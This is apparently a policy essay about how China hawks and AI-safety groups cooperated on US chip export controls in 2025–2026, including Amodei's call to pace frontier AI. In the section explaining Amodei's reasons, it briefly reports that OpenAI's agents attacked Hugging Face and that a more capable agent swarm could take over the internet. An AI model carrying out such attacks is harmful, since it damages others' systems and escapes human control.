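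The Brookings essay made the case without relying on Nvidia's profits. It argued that leading models had become hard to tell apart in practice, and that the Chinese company Zhipu had matched American coding tools with a model that used only Chinese chips. On this view, the controls no longer kept much from China and shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The government could also attach conditions to sales. It limited H200 exports to China to half the volume sold to American customers, in response to concerns about shortages at home. It also took 25 per cent of the price and, because of concerns about China's army, required checks to keep the chips from military users.

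The strongest argument for selling chips, which Khan and Flynn had made in 2020, was that sales would keep China dependent on foreign suppliers. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial services company Gavekal, compared Nvidia's strategy to that of a drug dealer, who first hooks the customer and then has power over him. A safety advocate who wants China to accept limits on AI one day could see some value in that kind of power over China.

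But China would become dependent on American chips only if it were willing to keep buying them. Amodei wrote in January 2026, "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips". He argued that China was determined to build its own industry and would use imports to sustain itself in the meantime. The Chinese government's behaviour that year supported his view. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that China had not let its companies buy H200s and that none had been sold. In August Nvidia told regulators that Beijing was restricting purchases.

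Beijing's restrictions also make it hard to say how much harm the sales policy did. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by that date. If each chip had matched an H200, delivering them all would have increased China's stock of about two million H100-equivalents by more than 40 per cent.

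Those who argued for selling chips to China disagreed with both groups. Hawks thought that selling chips to Chinese companies would strengthen the Chinese state, while Sacks thought it would weaken China's chip industry. Safety advocates thought extremely powerful AI might arrive soon, an idea Krishnan considered refuted. The administration also sought, in its AI Action Plan, to discourage AI regulation by US states, so safety groups lobbying for testing rules faced many of the same officials as hawks lobbying for chip controls.

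Hawks and safety advocates also shared some corporate opponents. A trade association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft resisted stronger export controls. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which had cited the threat from China in arguing against SB 1047. In 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million to support "pro-AI" candidates and oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI. These opponents gave the two groups a reason to work together even if neither changed its views.

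### Joint campaigns against the H20 and H200

People from both groups signed the same letter within weeks of the July 2025 decision to allow H20 sales. *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025) had 20 signatories and came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for rules on AI companies. Its head, Brad Carson, was listed first. The others included Pottinger, Feith, Cass and Sobolik, two analysts from the hawkish think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, and Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, which studies innovation policy.

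The letter gave four reasons to stop the sales. The H20 was better than the H100 at running trained models, a task that developers expected to become more important. Chinese companies had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, and making them would use components and factory time that Nvidia could have used for American customers. The Chinese army would benefit from chips sold to civilian companies. Giving way on the H20 would encourage China, and the 24 other countries that needed similar licences, to ask for more.

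A China hawk could have made every argument in the letter. It does not mention loss of control, dangerous models or time for safety work, and it ends by calling the sales "a question of national security". The signatories may have chosen these arguments because they were writing to a commerce secretary who cared about American industry. But an official who read only this letter would not have learned that any signatory had a different reason for signing.

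ARI had used an even more commercial argument before the government restricted the H20 that April. MacKenzie's *ARI Urges Commerce to Restrict H20 Chip Exports* reports that ARI told Commerce a restriction would give the administration more leverage in its trade dispute with China. Using the restriction to bargain over trade would use up leverage that other safety advocates wanted to save for an AI agreement.

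Later in 2025 both groups supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have required companies to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists Pottinger, Feith, McGuire and Carson among the bill's supporters. ARI and Cass's organisation, American Compass, also sent the Senate a joint letter that summed up the policy as "serve American buyers first" (ARI, *ARI, American Compass Urge Senate to Keep GAIN AI Act in NDAA*).

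The GAIN AI Act conflicted with the hope of slowing China without speeding up the United States, because it was meant to move scarce chips to American companies, universities and start-ups. ARI may not share that hope, since its members can want rules for AI companies without wanting them to have fewer chips.

The act's fate also showed how strong the opposition to both groups was. The Senate approved it in October 2025 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Congress removed it from the bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it.

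The H200 decision in December brought more hawks into open conflict with Trump's advisers. Sullivan told *The New York Times*, "This decision is nuts." In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, Khawam (2026) wrote that the administration had upended a years-long bipartisan consensus.

The fight soon divided Republicans. Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026) describes a public argument between Mast and Sacks over the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review chip exports. The activist Laura Loomer called the bill "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight" and warned that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, could use it to approve sales to China if his party won the next election. Mast replied that she was repeating Nvidia's talking points. Everyone in this argument claimed to be tough on China, so hawkish language alone was a poor guide to who wanted the chips sold. Democrats won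 the House that November, and Jeffries promptly said he strongly supported restricting chip sales.

### What safety-linked groups asked for in 2026

In April 2026, the White House accused China and other countries of industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. ARI responded with a letter to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, asking the administration to bar exports of advanced chips that could help China do this (Defense One, *Experts call for halt of AI chip exports to China*, 2026). Eric Gastfriend, ARI's executive director, argued that a company needs computing power to query an American model on a large scale, and more to train and run a copy.

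Reports from American companies gave the complaint some basis. Anthropic had accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Chip limits would be an indirect remedy, though, because the companies could still use chips they already had or rented. Defense One itself judged that limits could slow Chinese developers but probably wouldn't stop distillation.

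Another reason for safety advocates to worry about distillation is that a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards, which may make it more dangerous than either the original or a weak model. The passage that Defense One quotes is instead about keeping China from getting American capabilities.

The alliance was clearest in a letter that 22 people sent to the leaders of Congress on 17 June. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) asked for five measures in the next defence bill. Four were bills on chip sales, rented computing power, smuggling and chipmaking machines, and the fifth would punish distillation. The signatories included analysts from three conservative think tanks, the Hudson Institute, the American Enterprise Institute and the Heritage Foundation, as well as Gastfriend and Brendan Steinhauser of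 the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven people signed both this letter and the 2025 letter on the H20: Feith, Sobolik, Samuel Hammond, Mark Montgomery, James Mulvenon, Craig Singleton and Liza Tobin. ARI also took part both times, first through Carson and then through Gastfriend. The group was fairly stable for Washington, and it had widened its requests from one chip to the whole supply chain.

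The letter again gave only the hawks' reasons. It called the American effort "inseparable" from competition with China and warned that Chinese progress would make the race "far harder to win". Hawks might describe their own position that way, but by signing, safety advocates who think racing is one of the causes of the danger endorsed an account of AI that they reject elsewhere.

Safety-minded donors also paid for work on enforcement. Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025) records a grant of $240,597 that Open Philanthropy recommended in March 2025. The money was for research and workshops on why companies fail to comply with the chip controls, and for an enforcement plan that several government agencies could use. The grant was much smaller than the $55 million that launched CSET.

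The grant is a rare case in which both partners recorded their reasons. Open Philanthropy filed it under potential risks from advanced AI. The recipient, the Institute for Security and Technology, described the same project in *IST Launching AI Chip Export Control Initiative with Support from Open Philanthropy* (2025) as a response to "malicious actors" who threatened American security and competitiveness. These reasons are compatible, and the funder and the institute could work out together how to catch smugglers without agreeing on why smuggling mattered most. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

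### Rules for American companies

In June 2026 a federal order restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, a restriction similar to the export controls the company had argued for. The order was a poor test of the alliance because hawks could welcome it for keeping American technology from China, and safety advocates could welcome it for limiting who could use a powerful system. Neither group had to say whether Anthropic should have built the models or what it should be allowed to do with them in the United States.

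The September calls to slow down were more demanding. Amodei wanted a slower pace, while Trump was reluctant to add guardrails. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on chip controls that December, two senators agreed about keeping advanced chips from China but differed widely on AI development at home.

*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) includes the opening statements of the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren. Scott said that the United States was in a global race that somebody would win and that "Sitting this race out is not an option". Warren said "We need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for that in the next Congress. She then set that question aside and said that, whatever people thought of regulating AI, she had not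 met an American who wanted China's army to use American AI against the United States.

Warren isn't a typical safety advocate, and Scott wasn't answering Amodei. But the hearing showed how the chip agreement worked in practice. The two senators could act together on exports because they didn't have to settle whether American companies should slow down. Scott asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". A safety campaign could use the same phrase, but safety advocates mostly want oversight of what companies build, while Scott wanted oversight of whom they sold chips to.

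Hawks are divided on oversight of American developers. Krishnamoorthi proposed an AGI Safety Act, whereas Feith, who signed both joint letters, wants light regulation at home. Supporting chip controls therefore doesn't predict whether a hawk will accept limits on American developers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation found different allies for its domestic work. Its *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* promotes a letter against a proposal to use the defence bill to override state AI laws. The signatories came from 43 states and included 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent. So AI regulation has plenty of conservative support, but these were state politicians who wanted to keep their power to legislate, whatever their views on China.

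Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus by the end of November 2026. The members want to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, wording that suits both groups because it leaves open what happens when the two aims conflict. Members were already having trouble agreeing on a more specific proposal. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was revising the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting of safety incidents, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

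### The bills of late 2026

The chip bills had much broader support. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, lists Warren and the Republican Tom Cotton among the co-sponsors of the Senate version. Banks described the bill as part of an "AI arms race" with the Chinese Communist Party. Another co-sponsor, the Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, told the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that shipping advanced chips to America's main competitor was "a sure way to lose" America's lead.

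By mid-July three of the bills were due to go into the Senate's version of the defence bill. ARI had endorsed all three. *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* (Rocco) reports Carson saying that American leadership in AI was at risk if competitors such as China could get the best chips and machines. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quotes a Chinese embassy spokesman accusing Washington of turning trade and technology into weapons.

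| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Blocks sales of the most advanced chips to China and restricts remote access to them | Congressional leaders agreed to include it in the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes Commerce require location tracking or stock checks for exported AI chips | Congressional leaders agreed to include it |
| MATCH Act | Pushes allies to restrict chipmaking machines, then extends US controls to foreign suppliers | Congressional leaders agreed to include it in a softer form |
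| Remote Access Security Act | Gives Commerce power over chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Not one of the three bills; AI Overwatch has provisions with a similar purpose |

In the latest report on the three bills, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg cites anonymous sources who said that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that he gave it on 3 December, just before Huang's hearing. None of the three was law yet, and Congress still had to pass the whole defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

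Accounts of the AI Overwatch Act differ on how long its ban would last. Eastland says the bill would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues say the revised text would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips. Mast originally proposed that Congress review individual exports, which would have left more room for case-by-case decisions. The softened MATCH Act would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China, while an earlier version would have banned that servicing.

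Supporters could agree on the package, but it both helps and hinders the safety advocates' plans. Location tracking could help verify an international agreement, and tighter controls on machines could preserve American bargaining power for longer. But a ban written into law would stop a president from offering Beijing Blackwell chips in return for limits on dangerous AI, unless Congress changed the law. Hawks who distrust bargains with China would see that as a benefit.

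### How the Nvidia affair changed policy

In late October 2026, American newspapers reported that intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Huang had worked for China. The allegation is unproved, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump pressed it to.

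The affair seems to have sped up policies that already existed. The three bills had been in the Senate's defence bill for months. Nvidia had warned in July that the proposed limits on remote access could hurt its business, so officials had been working on the November rule before the reports about Huang's private life. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report in the Hindustan Times, Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials then advanced stalled rules. Khan, now at his own think tank, called the affair "an accelerant". On 23 November, Commerce also added seven South-East Asian companies to its Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation over suspected smuggling.

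The elections make the affair's effect hard to measure. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and many of them had promised to regulate AI. Their leaders would have had reasons to investigate Nvidia and the administration even without the affair. By mid-November, the White House had added language on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act but had not endorsed the bills.

According to the *Journal*, the affair strengthened both those who wanted more AI regulation and those who wanted tougher controls on China. A senior Democratic staffer predicted that Democrats who might not have been hawkish before would now take hawkish positions on many issues. That would enlarge the chip coalition by moving supporters of regulation towards the hawks, without requiring any hawk to support a safety rule.

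Some opponents kept fighting the chip measures. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked for a defence bill without them, to avoid harming the industry. Reports differ on whether Huang was still among the opponents. In a story carried by The Standard, Reuters described a notable shift at Nvidia, which had signalled openness to government limits on exports to America's adversaries. The Korea Times reported in the same week that Huang was "doubling down" on selling to China.

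The two accounts can be reconciled, because Huang had made concessions on the most advanced chips and on tracking but still opposed a ban on all sales to China. In his written statement to Congress, he accepted some limits for national security and argued that American companies should compete within them. At the hearing he said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Nvidia had by then stopped shipping H200s to China and told some foreign cloud providers to use software that tracks where its chips are. When Banks reminded Huang that he had called the GAIN AI Act detrimental to the country, he said he didn't recall it.

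### What kind of alliance it was

If the two groups had bridged their frames, they should have taken joint positions beyond chips. They did so only in a limited sense, because although their campaigns spread from the H20 to chipmaking machines, rented computing power and distillation, each of these measures keeps American technology from China, which hawks already have their own reasons to support. Neither the H20 letter nor the June 2026 letter calls for safety tests on American models or for an AI agreement with China.

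An incompletely theorized agreement fits this record better. The partners could work together on any question where their different reasons led to the same answer, but they had no common answer on SB 1047, the pace of development or what Washington should get in return for selling chips to Beijing again. Still, the prediction that such questions would end the agreement was too strong. When the partners disagreed about domestic rules, they pursued those separately and kept signing letters about exports. Having the same opponents in the White House and at Nvidia probably helped, since a group that left the alliance over regulation would have made it easier for Sacks to win on chips.

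ARI's other work also suggests that safety advocates had not simply adopted the hawks' diagnosis. Besides defending state AI laws, the group welcomed news of American talks with China on AI safety and published a poll finding that Republicans wanted Trump to negotiate with China on AI. Headlines for both appear on the same web page as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which celebrates another anti-smuggling bill. ARI evidently saw no contradiction between restricting China's access to chips and talking to its government.

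But the agreement was lopsided. Safety-linked groups signed texts describing a race the United States had to win, while their hawkish co-signatories didn't have to endorse anything about losing control of AI. Krishnamoorthi and "Superintelligence Strategy" combined the two concerns, but most of the joint lobbying left out loss of control. This made hawks easier to recruit, but it also meant that when safety groups asked Congress to act on AI and China, they often repeated the reasoning that opponents of SB 1047 had used against a safety law.

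## How safety advocates changed their views on cooperation with China

The safety groups that signed the joint letters may have used the hawks' language only to persuade Congress. Safety advocates' own publications are a better guide to their views on China, and some of those views changed. In 2013, researchers who feared an AI catastrophe recommended building trust between nations. In January 2025, Amodei argued for keeping chips from China without mentioning an agreement with Beijing. In September 2026, he asked for both the chip restrictions and an agreement.

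### The 2013 model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Nick Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Carl Shulman was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

In the model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner builds a working AI with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also differ in what they want, and the size of this difference is called enmity, e. It ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

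Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team was going to win anyway, which has a probability of 1 ÷ n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ ÷ (e × n) when µ is less than e × n. The number of teams and the enmity between them matter equally, because the formula multiplies them. If µ is 1, six teams with an enmity of 0.75 face a 78 per cent chance of disaster. Removing one team reduces it to 73 per cent, but if excluding that team raises enmity to 0.9, the chance returns to 78 per cent.

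A lead becomes important when the teams know one another's capabilities. If the best team is ahead of the second by Δ, the second can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's. That isn't worth the risk as long as the leader's safety level is at most Δ ÷ e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so the leader can be that safe and still win. With an enmity of 0.75, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.45 allows 0.6.

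The model therefore offers support to both sides of the later argument over chip controls. Controls reduce risk by excluding developers and lengthening the lead, but increase it by making rivals more hostile. They make the leader safer only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity does. That lead is the gap between first and second place, which controls can't widen if the top two companies are both American.

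Armstrong and colleagues suggested reducing enmity by building trust between nations, sharing technologies and merging rival projects. Refusing to sell chips to China goes against that advice. They also found that risk generally rises as teams learn more about one another, because a leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts corners on safety. This gives safety advocates reason to doubt that chip registries will calm fears, though Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy makes agreements harder to reach. Their model of a race has no governments or treaties and ends after one round, so it can't be used to tell which effect of the controls is larger.

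### Amodei's argument for a lead

Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China would be bad for safety. In October 2024, his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" explained how democracies should win one. The essay is mostly about cures, growth and peace, and it gives this strategy, an entente of democracies, only a few paragraphs. The democracies would restrict their adversaries' access to chips and gain a military advantage. Eventually even their worst adversaries would be better off accepting their terms and giving up the contest, so China would get an agreement only after losing the race.

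Three months later, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones at a lower cost. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei denied that this showed the controls had failed. He judged DeepSeek's underlying model to be close to American models seven to ten months older. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

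He then wrote that if China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might take a commanding lead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have the AI, and they might make a temporary lead last by using AI to build better AI. Amodei called well-enforced export controls the most important factor in which of these happened. He added in a footnote that he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, but that China should still share in the medical and scientific benefits. He did not discuss negotiating with Beijing or the risk of losing control of an American system.

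The following month, Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Amodei how someone who had long warned about racing came to support the controls. Amodei replied that the two positions "aren't really opposed". He still worried about a race, especially one in which the two countries were evenly matched. This is consistent with the 2013 model, in which the leader takes no precautions if its rival is equally capable.

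Anthropic's public arguments became more hawkish over the next year. In a company statement, Amodei used a hawkish argument to defend safety rules. He was answering the claim that state AI laws would hand China the lead, which had also helped opponents of SB 1047. He said the real risk was filling Chinese data centres with American chips, and that he agreed with the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Josh Hawley about it.

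Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025, Chhabra (2025) criticised the administration he had served in for not acting decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead. Harvey (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO* that, a month later, Amodei compared selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei also asked for transparency laws and mandatory disclosures about how models behave. Quartz described the package as incremental regulation "designed to buy time rather than freeze progress".

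### Adding an agreement with Beijing

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei argued that the export controls and transparency laws he had backed were no longer enough. He treated Anthropic's Mythos Preview model as the turning point.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. When he named this goal, he linked to "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that employees of leading AI companies had published in July. His plan had three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

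Amodei said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

The New Indian Express' opinion article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* says Amodei proposed four levels of agreement with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third included a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. According to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), he wrote that slowing down worldwide "will require cooperation with China". In the 2024 essay, China was to accept the democracies' terms, but in this one it would also help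 decide how fast everyone could go.

Amodei did not soften his position on chips to make cooperation easier. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* adds that he wanted to stop unauthorised distillation and keep a lead "as large as possible". The letter that hawks and safety groups sent to Congress in June covered the same five subjects, and "as large as possible" is close to Sullivan's wording.

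Chinese officials and newspapers reacted mainly to this part. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering" and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Qian had predicted this reaction when she objected to calling export controls "AI safety". Still, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular AI dialogue later that month.

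The New Indian Express article questions whether Amodei's two requests are compatible. It uses a race model from researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. In one outcome, called Trust, both countries would rather pause but each fears the other will cheat. In another, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The article says Amodei assumes Subversion and relies on export controls to prevent the sprint. But in the model, Subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips.

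That would make information about accidents more useful than chip controls, yet by the article's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. His approach is partly defensible, because a trailing country without enough chips can't advance very fast even if it wants to. The controls might therefore protect an American slowdown even if they don't persuade China to join it.

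Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why anyone should assume the United States would still control AI that was powerful enough to outweigh China's advantages in manufacturing, energy and engineering. Amodei's fear of a Chinese lead is strongest when AI is that powerful, and so is the fear that nobody could control it.

Amodei published a second part on 30 November. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles for legislation, which cover risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI and pacing in general. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile news item, Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work.

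Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, which makes it better evidence than OpenAI's pauses that a company will spend time on safety before something goes wrong. He put the American lead over China at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a six-week delay would use up 12 to 23 per cent of it. A legally required 90-day wait could use up half of a six-month lead if it delayed the next model by the full 90 days.

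### Why his position moved

Amodei's partnership with hawks came too late to explain his first change of view. He proposed the entente three months before his article with Pottinger, and before DeepSeek's R1 shook American confidence. R1 therefore can't have caused the change, though earlier Chinese progress may have worried him.

Amodei's expectations about timing are a better explanation. A lead of a year or two matters far more to someone who expects decisive AI within three years than to someone who expects it in thirty. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic predicted systems comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. Amodei had also gone from being a researcher at OpenAI in 2017 to running, by 2024, a company that would benefit if its Chinese rivals had fewer chips. Anthropic did give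 up some business for this policy when it stopped selling its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

Amodei gave two reasons for his 2026 call to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. Both reasons are plausible and mostly fit the timing of his change in view. But he had already called export controls insufficient in June, the month before the attack, so the attack probably reinforced a change that had already begun.

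China's progress may explain why he wanted Beijing's agreement and not just an American slowdown. In early 2025 he had imagined using part of a one- or two-year lead to work on safety, but by late 2026 he thought American companies were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) notes that he recognised this limited how far democracies could slow down alone. For a longer delay, he needed China's cooperation.

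Commercial motives are harder to rule out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing everyone down. The leading company gains the most from a rule that preserves the current ranking. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Anthropic's competitors Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Their support makes it less likely that the plan served only Anthropic, but all four companies could still benefit from rules that newcomers would struggle to meet.

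The proposal displeased the White House, and Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that might let China get ahead. If Amodei had chosen his position to suit the administration, he would have kept asking for chip controls and left out the call for a slowdown.

The alliance with hawks is most visible in his position on chips, which stayed the same. He had wanted to deny China chips since 2024, and by 2026 his list of measures matched the hawks' list. Working with Cotton, Hawley and Pottinger may have made it harder for him to offer chips to Beijing, even in exchange for a safety agreement. But he still asked for that agreement, which many of those allies distrusted.

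### Four positions on chips and agreements

Other safety advocates shared many of the same fears but reached different conclusions. The positions below are the published views of executives, institutes and essayists, so they show the range of opinion but not how many safety researchers hold each one.

| Position | AI chips for China now | Chips in a later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Secure a lead, then negotiate | Refuse | Offer access or other benefits from a position of strength |
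| Make the controls the basis of a treaty | Refuse | Sell to countries that accept inspections and safety rules |
| Run controls and engagement in parallel | Refuse | Leave chips out of the safety talks |
| Drop the controls to rebuild trust | Sell | Apply the same limits to both countries |

### Securing a lead first

Supporters of a US lead in AI think China will take limits seriously only if it can't expect to overtake the United States by ignoring them. In a paper that compares two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that America's task is mainly "to avoid squandering our advantage". It recommends locking in a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it thinks would also help the US engage Chinese experts on safety.

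Chhabra gave a more commercial version of this argument in his interview with ChinaTalk. He described three races, to build the best models, to spread them around the world and to put them to use, and wanted to keep American hardware out of Chinese data centres in all three. Only the first has much to do with giving developers time for safety work, while the other two would be reasons for the controls even if every American model were perfectly safe.

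A lead might also make an agreement less necessary. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (December 2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They benefit from distillation, published research, stolen secrets and knowing which techniques have already worked. The article calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind a leader.

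If American companies held each new model back for six months of testing, Chinese companies would have nothing new to learn from during that time, so the gap might hardly change. The earlier example of a six-month pause assumed that Chinese developers would continue at full speed, which now looks too pessimistic for delays of this kind. Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shrink their lead more, though the article says they would probably keep some of it. It concludes that the United States could regulate AI without a deal. That would allow caution sooner, but American limits would not bind a Chinese company that eventually reached the same capabilities.

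The plan to negotiate after making the lead as large as possible sets no point at which to start talks, because the lead could always be larger. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling trade with China to win a deal that binds both countries.

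### Using the controls as the basis of a treaty

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear sites, to check that each country regulates its most powerful AI properly. A second agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would change the chip controls so that only countries that passed could import the best AI chips.

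Under the American rules, a Chinese laboratory needs a licence to buy chips, however good its safety record. Under Belfield's plan, China could gain access by accepting inspections, and any government that refused them would lose it. The plan would start with the chip identifiers and international registry that Sastry and colleagues also suggested, then add random audits and, after those, features built into the chips.

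Belfield thinks chips are well suited to this because so few companies make them. Each item controlled by the main group of nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Inspectors could also send coded challenges to random chips in a data centre. If a chip didn't reply in time, it might be busy with an undeclared training run. The inspectors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

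He assumes that better AI will keep requiring much more computing power. He expected a leading training run in 2030 to need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of electricity, which would be hard to hide. He admits that his proposals would be much less attractive if efficient algorithms changed that. The Chinese models that beat GPT-4 with a fraction of its computation suggest that this may already be happening.

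The existing American export controls made Belfield's proposed treaty easier to imagine. Officials had justified the controls by military rivalry, but Belfield, a safety researcher, presents the treaty as an extension of them. He thinks the full system could take decades, and in his plan for a joint AI project between the United States and its allies, agreements with adversaries come last.

In November 2025, MIRI proposed a more urgent plan, a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until countries could develop it safely. Members would cap the size of training runs, ban research that led towards superintelligence, and check compliance by tracking AI chips and their use. MIRI wanted this level of verification because it assumed that the parties would not trust one another. China would be a founding partner, whereas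 Belfield would have the allies build most of the system first.

MIRI's staff worked for years on the technical problem of aligning AI before they turned to campaigning, and the treaty reflects their pessimism about solving that problem in time. Their case for tracking chips doesn't depend on the hawks' reasons. Other groups that want to stop AI development also ask for an agreement that includes China. According to Astral Codex Ten, even Pause AI, which the blog considers the most extreme of these groups, primarily asks for an international treaty that China would have to sign.

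Any such treaty also has to limit something inspectors can check. Amodei offered the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which Washington and Moscow limited their nuclear missiles, as a model for his speed limit. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles but can't show whether an AI system in a data centre is training its successor or answering routine questions. Logs kept inside the chips might help inspectors distinguish the two, but nobody has shown that such logs could measure how fast an AI system is improving itself.

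### Keeping controls and engagement separate

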